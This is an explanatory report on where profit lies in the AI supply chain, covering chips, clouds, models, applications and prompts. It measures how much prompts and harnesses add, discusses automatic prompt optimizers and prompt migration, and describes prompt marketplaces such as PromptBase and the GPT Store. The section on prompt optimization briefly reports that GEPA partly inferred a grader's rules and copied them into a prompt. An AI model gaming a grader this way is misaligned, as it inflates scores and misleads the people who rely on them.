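# Prompts, applications and models: where value lies in AI and how well it can be defended

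## What is sold in the AI business, and what makes a profit last?

The AI business is a chain of companies that sell to one another. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, cloud companies rent computing time to the developers of AI models, and those developers sell the use of their models to the public and to other firms, which build applications on them. An application may be only a page of written instructions for a model that somebody else owns. The cost of making these products varies widely. A person can write a page of instructions in an afternoon, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The cost of copying them varies just as much, and it strongly affects which sellers can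 earn a lasting profit.

### From chips to prompts

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the supply chain into five layers, which are computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Profits are easier to follow if training data is counted as part of the models trained on it, and if each application is separated from the text and settings that steer its model, because the costs of copying the two are so different.

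Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run large models, but it owns no chip factory. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes how the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips and depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells the lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) for the newest generations of chips. Nvidia's customers are mainly cloud companies and other operators of data centers. For the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centers, and a gross margin of 74.8%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. That cost is mostly manufacturing for a chip designer, and mostly inference (running a trained model to answer requests) for a seller of models or applications.

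Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centers, alongside some of their own design. They rent the machines to ordinary companies and, on a very large scale, to model developers. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, with payments running to 2045.

The developers' product is the foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many different applications can run. It consists of weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. It is an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot publishes the weights for anyone to download, and other firms charge for hosting it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are frontier models (among the most capable available at a given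 date), keep those weights private and sell access. Some customers pay a monthly subscription. Others use an API, an interface for sending requests to a model they do not hold, and are billed by the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest.

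Applications are products that people can use without knowing about prompts or models, such as a chat window or a coding assistant. Model developers sell their own applications. Many other applications are wrappers, meaning their main capability comes from another firm's model through an API.

An application's maker steers the model with a configuration, which is everything that changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. The configuration includes prompts (text given to a model to obtain an output), worked examples, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the settings of the harness, the software that feeds the model context, gives it tools and checks its work. Some people sell prompts by themselves, but configurations mostly reach customers inside applications. A developer can rewrite a configuration in minutes, whereas changing the weights takes further training.

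### One request and the money behind it

Suppose a lawyer subscribes to a contract-review application and asks it one question, whether the supplier can raise its prices next year. The quantities in this example are invented, but the token prices are the Opus 5.5 prices above.

The question is perhaps 15 tokens long. The harness adds the application's system prompt, an instruction that its maker attaches to every conversation (such as "quote the clause you rely on"), along with the tool descriptions and the relevant pages of the contract. The request is now 10,000 tokens long, nearly all of which the lawyer never sees. It goes through the API to a data center, where the model produces a 500-token reply. The harness checks that the quoted clause appears in the contract before it displays the answer.

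The input costs 4 cents and the output 1 cent, so the application's maker owes the model's owner 5 cents. The lawyer has already paid for the month and owes nothing extra. The model's owner pays a cloud company for the use of its machines, and the cloud company has already paid for the chips. If the harness runs as an agent, calling the model repeatedly as it reads files and checks its work, twenty such calls cost a dollar, or somewhat less with the discounts that model developers give on repeated input. The application's maker can also buy access to the model through a cloud company's catalog, in which case the cloud company both rents out the machines and sells the model.

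Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn writes, while Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill no matter how little its customers use. The same prospectus figures show why a healthy gross margin doesn't guarantee a profit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers' tokens, or about 15 cents of each dollar. Computing for research and development took another 60 cents.

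### Making value and keeping it

If the application saves the lawyer an hour worth $200, it has created nearly $200 of value for 5 cents of inference. The price determines how the lawyer and the seller split that value. A single seller could charge $150 for the answer, but competition among ten sellers of the same answer would push the price down toward 5 cents, and the lawyer would keep almost all the value. Value capture is the part of the value that the seller keeps as profit, and a moat is anything that stops rivals from competing that profit away. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) raises the same problem for the whole industry. AI's gains could go to model providers, to the firms and workers that use the models, or to consumers, and the inventors of a very productive technology may get little of them.

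The most obvious moat is a product that is expensive to copy, and most young software companies lack one. In *Defensibility & Competition*, the technology investor Gil points out that if a handful of people built a product in under a year, another handful can, more or less by definition, clone it. Gil does not think this dooms wrappers, arguing that most successful software firms also started without a moat and acquired one later.

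Scale can also protect profits. A developer pays the large cost of training once, so its cost per customer falls as it gains customers, while a small rival has to spread a similar cost over fewer sales. Switching costs, which are whatever a customer loses or must redo when it changes supplier, are another protection. Gambacorta and Shreeti explain in *Unpacking the AI supply chain* that Nvidia's come from CUDA, the industry-standard software that programmers use to run its chips. Cloud providers charge fees for moving data out, and companies integrate cloud services into everything from storage to security. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts this with models, where a customer may need only to point its software at a different API. The paper offers no measurements to support its argument, but the difference it describes is plausible.

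Data can protect a seller if rivals cannot get it, though Gil considers this advantage overrated outside very large consumer products and certain specialized fields. Distribution, an existing route to customers, is probably more dependable. Microsoft gained ground quickly on the workplace chat service Slack by bundling its own product, Teams, with software its business customers already bought. Legal protection matters a lot in biotechnology and, in Gil's view, much less in most software.

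### Teece's argument

In 1986 the economist David Teece analysed what happens when an innovation is weakly protected from imitation. A revised version of his paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, starts with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner's inventor shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by then EMI had lost the market. Hospitals needed training, servicing and a supplier they trusted. EMI had none of these in place and was slow to see that they mattered. General Electric and a firm called Technicare had them, and once the scanner was on sale they could take it apart and copy its essential features.

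The argument depends on two concepts. The first is how easily an inventor can stop others from copying an invention. Protection is "tight" for the Coca-Cola formula and "loose" for a mathematical algorithm, which anyone can use after reading it. The second is complementary assets, the other things a firm needs in order to sell the invention, such as factories, service staff or distribution. Some are generic. Many factories can make running shoes, for example, so a shoe inventor can hire one on ordinary terms. Others are specialized, and a firm that builds them is spending money on something with no other use.

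When an invention is loosely protected, several firms offer it, and competition between them drives its price down. They still need the specialized asset, which none can build quickly, so its owner can charge them all. Teece allows that the owner could take all the profit from the invention in the extreme case of an airtight monopoly on that asset. When protection is tight, the inventor has time to buy or build what it lacks.

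Teece holds that complementary assets matter little early on, while firms are still competing over the product's design, and become decisive once one design wins and competition shifts to price. Whether AI has reached that point is open to dispute. It may have for chat windows but not for agents.

AI also has both tight and loose cases. Teece notes that secrecy protects an invention only if its owner can sell the product without revealing the technology. A model behind an API comes close to meeting this condition because customers receive its outputs but not its weights, though rivals can train their own models on those outputs (distillation). A prompt is much harder to protect, because a competitor who sees what an application does can try to write a similar prompt.

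*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies the same two concepts to generative AI, and the economist Joshua Gans reads it as a prediction that existing large firms will win. Teece is more pessimistic about inventors in general, writing in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018) that pioneers of technologies with uses across the whole economy typically keep "only a tiny fraction of the value". That is a broad historical claim, and Teece concedes that economists have made little effort to understand the problem.

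If Teece is right, it matters which layers have few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Layer | Index |
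|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | 1,410 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |

The cloud figure is debatable. Gambacorta and Shreeti give three companies nearly three-quarters of that market, which alone would put the index at roughly 1,700 or more, so the result depends on how one defines the market. The larger pattern, with very few suppliers around the chips and Nvidia earning a 75% margin, fits Teece's argument but doesn't prove it. Firms can also come to dominate a market by being better at what they do, as Akimitsu acknowledges, and a chip designer's margin during a building boom may partly reflect a shortage.

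### A 20-dollar subscription

In an invented example, the contract-review application costs $20 a month, and each request costs its maker the 5 cents worked out above. A light user sends 40 requests a month and a heavy user sends 600.

| Per user, per month | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost | $2 | $30 |
| Gross profit at $20 | $18 | −$10 |
| Gross margin at $20 | 90% | −50% |
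| Gross profit at $10 | $8 | −$20 |
| Gross margin at $10 | 80% | −200% |

With 900 light users and 100 heavy ones, the maker collects $20,000, pays the model's owner $4,800 and keeps a gross profit of $15,200, a margin of 76%. The light users' fees help cover the cost of the heavy users, which is why real subscriptions usually have limits. Anthropic's $20 plan, for example, includes a usage allowance and charges for more.

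Then a rival copies the prompt, builds a near-identical application on the same model and charges $10, with a cap of 100 requests a month, so no customer can cost it more than $5. A light user who switches saves $10 and loses nothing, but a heavy user would hit the cap and so has good reason to stay.

If the original maker matches the $10 price and everybody stays, its gross profit drops to $5,200. If it holds at $20 and 600 light users leave, its gross profit is $4,400 and the rival earns $4,800. Holding the price is the better choice only if at least 345 of the 900 light users stay, about 38%. Both products now use the same prompt, so whether the lawyers stay depends on whether their files, habits or firm-wide contracts make leaving a nuisance, or on whether they hear of the rival.

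The model's owner receives $4,800 a month in every one of these cases because nobody copied the model. Copying the application moved money from its maker to its customers and its rival. But the model's owner would face the same pressure as the application's maker if the rival could run the application just as well on a cheaper model.

The same test works at any layer, whether chips, clouds, models, applications or configurations. It measures how much money and time a competitor needs to offer something that customers accept as equal, then tracks the price after such copies appear. If the price falls to the cost of serving customers, nothing scarce remains. If it stays well above that cost, some asset is keeping it there, and an analyst should be able to name the asset and its owner.

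## How much does a good prompt or configuration add?

The value of a configuration is the difference between how well a model performs with it and how well the same model performs with a plainer one. Researchers can measure this by changing the instructions or the harness while keeping the model fixed. They can also change the model while keeping the instructions fixed, then compare the results to see how much of an improvement came from the configuration and how much from the model.

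### An experiment with image generators

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. In December 2023 the researchers paid 2,059 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person got one of 15 target pictures and, at random, one of three systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt. Participants did not know which system they were using.

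Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers dropped people who didn't follow the rules, which left 1,893 participants. They scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging how closely those images resembled the target.

People using DALL-E 3 outperformed people using DALL-E 2 by 0.19 standard deviations and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Those users had never seen the newer model, so any improvement had to come from the model itself. It accounted for 51% of the gain. Another 48% came from DALL-E 3 users writing better prompts for that model. Their prompts did not detectably improve results when run through DALL-E 2, so the extra description helped only with the newer model, which could use it.

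Automatic prompt rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 tended to add details that the person hadn't asked for, which is unhelpful when the task is to copy an image.

In mid-2025 the researchers repeated the design with a creative task. After exclusions, 1,857 people designed logos for invented organizations, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to match, so a language model compared the logos in pairs. DALL-E 3's lead was bigger, at 0.57 standard deviations, but about 93% of it came from the model. The 7% from prompting was not statistically different from zero, and automatic prompt rewriting made no significant difference.

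Adapting prompts to the new model helped only a little in both tasks. It accounted for half of a gain of 0.19 standard deviations in one, or about 0.09, and 7% of a gain of 0.57 in the other, or about 0.04. The experiment measured only what people gain by adjusting to an upgrade, so it is weak evidence of how much better a good prompt does than a careless one. It does suggest that people can pick up this skill quickly, since the participants were untrained members of the public and learned to write better prompts for DALL-E 3 in under half an hour.

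### Polite prompts and expert personas

Much popular advice about prompting concerns wording. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested some of it in *Prompting Science Report 1*, using GPQA Diamond, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They put every question 100 times to each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, under four prompts. One prompt specified the answer format, one left it open, one began "Please answer the following question", and one began "I order you to answer the following question".

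Over the whole test, polite requests and direct orders worked about equally well. The only significant difference was for GPT-4o mini under one of three pass marks. On individual questions, the wording made a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another 63 points more often with the other. These effects cancelled out, and there was no way to tell in advance which wording would suit which question.

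The format instruction did help, by making the models more consistent on questions they could already mostly answer. When a question counted as passed only if all 100 answers were right, removing the instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. When a majority of right answers was enough, the loss disappeared. This consistency is useful in a product that handles thousands of requests, though it doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

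Meincke and Mollick's lab at the Wharton School also tested whether six models answered graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law more accurately when told to act like experts. Accuracy did not improve consistently and sometimes fell, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

### The same model in different harnesses

A harness can affect performance in more ways than a prompt's wording can, partly because it determines what information the model receives when a tool fails. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On another leaderboard, scores for the same model differ by up to nearly 48 points across harnesses, while papers routinely present gains of 2 to 4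 points as meaningful progress in models.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models through four harnesses that accept any model, and also tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their makers' own models. On one of their three benchmarks, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in a harness called OpenHands and 30% in a more minimal one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands, so a buyer who tested the two models in only one harness could easily pick the wrong model. A model maker's own harness wasn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex wasn't the best for GPT on any of them.

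*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) paired ten models with seven harnesses on 274 work tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own machines.

Most of these figures come from a single run, and an agent's results usually vary from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with three harnesses and reran unchanged combinations to compare this variation with the effect of changing the harness. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair benchmark, changing the harness flipped the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. No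 harness did best with every model.

| Model and benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 30.2% | 57.1% | 27.0 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2% | 60.3% | 11.1 | Li and colleagues |
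| GPT-5.6 Sol, Harness-Bench | 66.5 | 73.1 | 6.6 | Yao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Harness-Bench | 25.9 | 65.1 | 39.2 | Yao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, SWE-bench Verified (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 | Liu and Han |

Some large gaps pass the rerun test, but they are specific to certain pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it doesn't let the model continue an answer that hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of those two by 14 points. Li and colleagues found similar problems in the transcripts they read. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which cut off Kimi K3 48 times. These look to me like faults that lower scores a lot until somebody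 notices them, and then take little work to fix.

Harnesses may differ more reliably in cost than in quality. For one model in Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, though for other models the difference was under 10%. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also scored lower. A cheaper harness can therefore improve an application's gross margin even if customers notice no difference in quality.

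### Software that writes the prompt

People used to improve prompts by tinkering, and software can now do this for them. DSPy, a programming framework, lets a developer specify what each step of an application should take in and produce, and then searches for prompts that do it well. One of its optimizers, MIPROv2, tries combinations of instructions and worked examples and uses the scores so far to choose which combinations to try next, as *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) explains. A more recent optimizer, GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, works roughly like this:

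1. The developer supplies a plain starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the answers.
2. The software runs the prompt on a few of the tasks. It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any written feedback on its errors.
3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The software tries the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score goes up, the prompt joins a pool, and the software scores it on a larger validation set.
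5. The software picks a prompt from the pool to rewrite next. It chooses at random among prompts that are the best so far on at least one validation task, because always refining the overall leader tends to get stuck.
6. When the budget of runs is used up, the software returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

One application used to test GEPA, a prompt optimizer, answers questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version is about a page long and explains that the first search usually covers only part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of one small parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. GPT-4.1 mini's score on this application's benchmark rose from 38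 to 69. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 65.2, and the average for Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, rose from 45.2 to 54.9. GEPA needed about 3,900 runs per benchmark, compared with 24,000 for a competing method that retrains the model's weights.

Automatic prompt optimization is cheap. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reran GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini at an average cost of $11.34 per benchmark, including final testing. Chen also built a much cruder optimizer, which shows a model a few random examples, asks for a prompt, scores the result and keeps the best one, without analyzing errors. It matched GEPA's average score of 61.1 and cost $7.70. GEPA did better on multi-step question answering, while the cruder method did better on following precise instructions. Most of these were single runs, so the match in average scores is approximate.

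Software adds most to very basic prompts and less to prompts a person has already worked on. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a hand-written prompt by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another, and made it about 4.5 times longer. On a set of mathematics problems in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a person's prompt added 2.0 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final answer and spelled out how to write it, so near misses that the grader had been rejecting became correct.

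I think prompt-writing skill is mostly no longer scarce because of this. Anyone with ten dollars and some scored examples can get a prompt about as good as a practiced writer's, and sometimes better. The scored examples are harder to get, and bad ones mislead the optimizer. In one of Chen's runs, an optimized prompt scored 96.7% on the small validation set but 51.5% on new questions, compared with 48.1% for the unoptimized prompt. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found that on a financial-analysis task GEPA had partly inferred the grader's rules and copied them into the prompt. They report a total gain of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 (though the scores they print are 0.19 apart) and attribute about a quarter of it to the copied rules. A company that makes a contract-review application can automate the wording of its prompts, but it still needs someone who knows which answers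 about contracts are right.

### Why a prompt goes stale

Model developers retire old models, so application makers eventually have to move their prompts to new models. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe doing this at their company, Tursio, which sells software for searching business databases. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting that model down, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview, which Tursio moved to next.

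Tursio's prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, the model Tursio had tuned them on. The same prompts passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, and these failures were enough to break the company's automated release process. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

The failures show why newer models can do worse with old prompts. GPT-4 filled in things the prompt left out. If a user asked for a figure "over time", it sorted the results by date. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and didn't sort them. For one step, the old prompt was a few short sentences with some examples, while the new one had to list each formatting rule. People who tune a prompt by trial and error leave out whatever the current model already does unasked, and they notice the omission only when a new model stops doing it.

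Tuning can also fit a prompt too closely to one model. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 and then gave them to other models. On algebra proofs, DeepSeek scored 100% with the optimized prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.0% with it, slightly below the 52.8% it got with a hand-written prompt. The percentages imply about 36 problems, so the gap between Claude's two scores is a single problem, and the test is weak evidence by itself. A larger test by Agrawal and colleagues was more encouraging. Prompts that GEPA had optimized on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to a different company's model, presumably because most of what a good prompt contains is about the task.

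Much of the damage from an upgrade may also be superficial. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examines forced moves between versions of commercial models. The latest move lowered scores on a test of instruction following by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under loose scoring. A human reader might not notice the difference, but it would matter to a program that expects an exact format. Some prompts also hold up better than others when the model changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers six families of models that judge search results. New versions misjudged some items that earlier ones had judged correctly, and this happened much more often with one prompt than with another in nearly every family.

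The advantage from tuning a prompt to a model lasts as long as the model does. For Tursio, that was about two years in one case and months in the other. Most of the work carries over to the next model, but the rest needs repair. This gives a firm that knows one developer's models well a modest reason to stay with that developer.

### Do better models need less steering?

On a fixed task, better prompts probably add less as models improve. Yang and Li tried four kinds of optimizer on a reasoning model, qwen3.8-flash, and found no significant gain on any of three business tasks. They argue that rewording a prompt won't help if the model lacks the knowledge or runs out of room to answer. A better prompt can help if the model misunderstands the instructions or gets the format wrong, but strong models make fewer of those mistakes. On 190 graduate-level science questions, the prompt optimizer GEPA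 went through 28 rounds of rewriting without finding an improvement it could accept. The evidence on the business tasks is weaker, because most of those tests used a search budget of 8 runs and 20 test examples. GEPA's own paper used thousands of runs, so Yang and Li could have missed modest gains. They also found that GEPA did help GPT-6 on the financial task, which is another reason for caution.

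Harness studies mostly agree. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and estimated that scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. They tried only two harnesses per model, which could understate how much a bad harness lowers scores.

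The exceptions come from hard tasks. Claude Opus 5 is far stronger than Qwen3.8-27B, yet its score on Terminal-Bench 4 varied by 27 points depending on the harness. On the much easier SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5's scores with three harnesses were within 2 points of each other. Long jobs give an agent more chances to hang, run out of context or misread an error, and a harness can prevent some of that. A better model can also benefit from instructions that wouldn't help a weaker one, as with DALL-E 3. I suspect that each new model makes configuration matter less for the jobs people already give it, and that people then give it harder jobs where configuration matters again.

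The value of a good prompt or configuration to a seller depends on what its rivals are doing. Careful work adds about 10 points over a one-line prompt on a mid-sized model. The lead over a competitor who has spent ten dollars on an optimizer and uses a decent harness is smaller, roughly 0 to 6 points, and the next model release may erase it.

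## Is there a market for prompts?

If anyone with ten dollars and some scored examples can produce a good prompt, a prompt sold on its own shouldn't sell for much. The limited sales records since 2022, when people began selling prompts, are consistent with this. A prompt costs a few dollars, and even the most successful sellers on the best-known marketplace have averaged a few hundred dollars a month.

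### PromptBase

Software developer Ben Stokes launched PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, in June 2022. According to the launch post on his blog, Tiny Projects' *Introducing PromptBase, my next tiny project!* (2022), he had needed a prompt to correct spelling mistakes in scanned text, couldn't find one for sale and spent hours writing one. The site opened with two prompts for sale and gave sellers 80% of the price.

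At first the site sold text prompts for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Tiny Projects' *A Big Pivot* (2022) recounts that Stokes almost abandoned the idea within two months, then got access to DALL-E and spent about five hours adapting the site to image prompts. Registered users then rose from 1,000 to about 2,500 in a week, around the time *The Verge* published an interview with one of the sellers.

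A seller uploads the prompt with a description, the name of the model it works on and some sample images. Most listings are templates, in which the buyer replaces the words in square brackets. One example in PromptBase's *Prompt Submission Guidelines* is a template for tiny 3D icons of a koala or anything else the buyer types in. Reviewers run each prompt and decline it if the results don't resemble the samples. They also decline prompts that are too narrow, such as "3D doctor animals with moustaches", but consider "3D animals with jobs" broad enough. Software compares every submission with the existing listings, because some buyers try to relist what they have bought.

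*Prompting DALL·E for Fun and Profit*, a newsletter article from the site's first year, gives prices of $1.99 to $4.99 and a commission of 20%. Stackviv's *Prompt Marketplaces*, a more recent blog post, puts typical prices at $1.99 to $9.99 and notes that new sellers can't charge more than $4.99 until they have a track record. Sellers now pay no commission on buyers who arrive through their own links.

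PromptBase has more than 310,000 prompts, according to G2's *Prompbase*, a directory entry that appears to repeat the company's own description. *PromptBase*, a profile on a site that tracks AI tools, estimates that the marketplace had 618,400 visits in December 2025, up from 487,100 the month before. Such estimates can be well off, but the two figures together imply about two visits a month for each prompt on sale. One visitor can look at many prompts, but most listings probably get little attention. Stokes had noticed the problem by November 2022. Tiny Projects' *New Prompt Problems* (2022) explains that a new prompt was visible on the front page for three or four hours, and after that it was almost impossible to find without searching for it.

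### What sellers earn

*Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of what prompt sellers earn. To estimate how much money was at stake in prompt theft, it added up the total sales that PromptBase disclosed for each of the top 50 sellers. Over nine months, those sellers sold about 45,000 prompts for an estimated $186,525. That is about $4.15 per prompt and $415 a month per seller, or roughly $330 if the 20% commission still has to be deducted. These were the most successful sellers on the site, so the typical seller must have earned less.

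One seller's account fits this average. The designer Justin Reckling told *The Verge* in 2022 that he typically sold three to five prompts a day, and that each prompt averaged two or three sales within a month or two (PetaPixel, *You Can Now Buy and Sell AI Image Prompts on a Marketplace*, 2022). Buyers then paid $2 to $5 per prompt, so a new prompt brought in about $3 to $12 after commission over that period. Reckling therefore needed many prompts on offer to keep up his daily sales.

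In February 2026 PromptBase (2026) announced a subscription for buyers, who pay $14 or $19 a month for ten downloads. The seller gets $1 per download, compared with $3.99 from an ordinary sale at $4.99. By default the subscription covers prompts that are more than 60 days old, cost $6.99 or less and haven't sold in the past 60 days. The company says these prompts "sit idle", and they are probably common, since it built a product around them. In its example, a seller might earn $30 to $50 a month from 30 prompts, which is one or two downloads per prompt. The example comes from a sales pitch, so actual earnings could easily be lower.

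### Arrow's information paradox

One would expect low prices for something that is cheap to make, but information in general is also difficult to sell. Kenneth Arrow described the problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once he has seen it, "he has in effect acquired it without cost" and has no reason to pay.

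Arrow also raises a separate problem. Any buyer can reproduce the information for almost nothing, so a single customer can end the seller's monopoly. Strong property rights would solve both problems, because a person who had seen the information would still need permission to use it. But Arrow doubts that any law could protect information completely, since using it productively reveals at least part of it.

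A buyer who can't inspect information before buying it may judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. Arrow objects that this leads people to buy the wrong things. Suppose most prompts on a site are worth about $4 to a buyer, and one of them would save a design studio $500. The studio can't tell it from the rest, so its seller can't charge much more than $4 and has little reason to spend a week improving it. This may partly explain why prices on PromptBase stay within such a narrow range, though competition from free prompts would have the same effect.

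Marketplaces address the paradox with sample outputs, which show a buyer what a prompt does without revealing its text. This works well for pictures, because a person can judge a visual style at a glance, and PromptBase's bestselling category is "unique styles". It works less well for the prompts that a business would pay more for. A lawyer choosing a contract-review prompt could read one excellent sample answer and still not know how often the prompt misses a clause. To find out, the lawyer would need a large set of contracts with known answers, and could then use an optimizer to write a prompt instead of buying one.

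Samples also give away part of what is for sale. Shen and colleagues built software that reconstructs a prompt from a picture made with it. PromptBase declines prompts that a visitor could guess from the title or the samples, so a listing has to show what the prompt does without making its wording easy to guess. Someone also has to check the samples, since sellers could post misleading ones. The $1 commission on a $4.99 sale has to cover payment processing and a share of the reviewing, including the review of prompts that nobody buys.

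Reputation can also help sustain a market for information. The economist Leppala argues that such a market can exist without legal protection, contrary to the conventional view. The price a buyer will pay depends partly on the seller's ability to get the knowledge and reliability in passing it on, so a trusted seller can keep customers even after the information has leaked. Prompt buyers tend to prefer sellers with good reputations and many past sales, according to *Online Prompt Pricing based on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Hierarchical Stackelberg Game* (2024). This probably helps established sellers most, because a newcomer with a better prompt has no sales record and, on PromptBase, has to start under the price cap.

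### The GPT Store

Arrow mentions that people can also profit from information by keeping it and using it. *PRSA* (2024), a study of prompt theft, similarly distinguishes marketplaces that sell the text of a prompt from applications that run it for the customer. An application can offer a free trial, so customers can test the prompt on their own problems before they pay.

OpenAI's GPT Store offered people who couldn't write software a way to earn money from prompts. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and sometimes added files and tools, and anyone can make one by filling in a form. When OpenAI opened the store in January 2024, it promised to start paying American builders that quarter according to how much people used their GPTs. In March it began testing payments with a small group of builders. OpenAI does not seem to have published what they earned.

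People made many custom GPTs, but most were rarely used. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) collected 334,000 of them and found that people created them in bursts around OpenAI's two main announcements about the store. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) found that in both stores it covers, more than 80% of GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations and very few had more than 10,000. If OpenAI had paid a hypothetical one cent per conversation, most GPTs would have earned less than a dollar, and one with 10,000 conversations would have earned $100.

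Many builders had other plans for making money. The study with the larger count also looked at builders who advertised their GPTs on an outside directory, and found that a substantial proportion were trying to send users to their blogs or to paid services elsewhere online. The proportion may be lower among all builders, since those who advertise are likely to be more commercially minded. Using a GPT as a free advertisement seems a sensible response to a store with hundreds of thousands of near-substitutes and no dependable payments.

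### Skills

Since late 2025, much of the sharing has moved to skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for an AI agent, often with scripts and reference material. Anthropic published the format as an open specification in 2025. An agent normally loads only a short description of each skill until a task requires the full instructions, so a user can install many skills without filling up the model's context. A law firm's skill might contain a checklist for supplier contracts and a script that finds every clause mentioning a price.

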